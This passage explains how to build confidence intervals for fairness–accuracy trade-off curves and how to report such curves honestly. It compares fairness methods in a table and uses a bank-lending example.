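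The upper limit depends only on counted decisions, so it remains valid even if the surrogate was poor or training stopped too early. A bad network only makes the limit higher than necessary. The lower limit is harder to establish, because one network may fail to reach a lower disparity that another could reach. Taufiq and colleagues therefore train two more networks separately and lower the limit by the largest improvement either makes over the main network. They had to lower it for only two of twelve curves, but a network they did not train might still do better.

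These intervals help to distinguish poor methods from chance variation in the test sample. On COMPAS, the same model produced visibly different curves on two test samples, and one looked clearly worse for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, but both lay within the intervals. Across all datasets and three fairness metrics, Taufiq and colleagues counted how often each method's results were worse than the upper limit.

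| Method | Share of results worse than the upper limit |
|---|---|
| Second model that guesses the group | 45% |
| Group adjustments after training | 35% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% |
| Agarwal and colleagues' method | 21% |
| Linear penalty | 14% |
| Penalty based on a smooth density estimate | 3% |
| Separate network for each λ | 2% |
| One network for all λ | 0% |

The zero in the last row is expected, because the intervals are built around that network. The single network's main advantage is its shorter total training time. It took about 105 minutes to train, whereas most of the alternatives needed 40 models at 85 to 100 minutes each. The linear penalty did better here than the log-sigmoid, even though its surrogate has worse theoretical properties. This is another reason to judge methods by their decisions on held-out data.

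Each interval covers one accuracy level at a time. If the bank wants 95% confidence in twenty points at once, it can apply a simple correction and divide the permitted risk of error by twenty. In the Adult example, this widens the margin for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.026 and the margin for disparity from 0.041 to 0.056. The method needs calibration data from the population where the bank will use the model, so it does not protect against later changes in that population.

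### How to report a curve

Many papers remove dominated points after measuring all the models on the test data. Wei and Niethammer do this with models from several random splits, and Ye and colleagues highlight the undominated models among their 1,000. This makes a curve look better than it is. Suppose ten models all have a true error rate of 0.20 and a true disparity of 0.10, and the test measurements of these have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05. On average, about three of the ten will appear undominated. They will look like a trade-off curve, with the lowest error rate near 0.185 and the lowest disparity near 0.02, although there is no trade-off between the models.

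To avoid this, the bank should select models on validation data and then measure every selected model on separate test data. It should plot all of them, including any that are dominated on the test data. The number of models that change order between the two samples shows how far a user can trust a small change in preference.

A trade-off plot should show the error rate against the disparity of the actual decisions, and state the decision threshold and exactly how disparity is defined. A second plot, of the same models' losses, would show whether the surrogates changed the order of the models. Each group's rate of positive decisions should also be reported, because the disparity is zero whether both groups have a 30% approval rate or nobody is approved. The trade-off plot should include a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision. A hypervolume is hard to interpret without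 its reference point and the constant classifier's hypervolume on the same data.

Each point on the trade-off curve needs an interval for both accuracy and disparity. Retraining with different random seeds shows variation that an interval for a single model leaves out. A bank that uses the test plot to choose a model needs a fresh sample to estimate that model's disparity.
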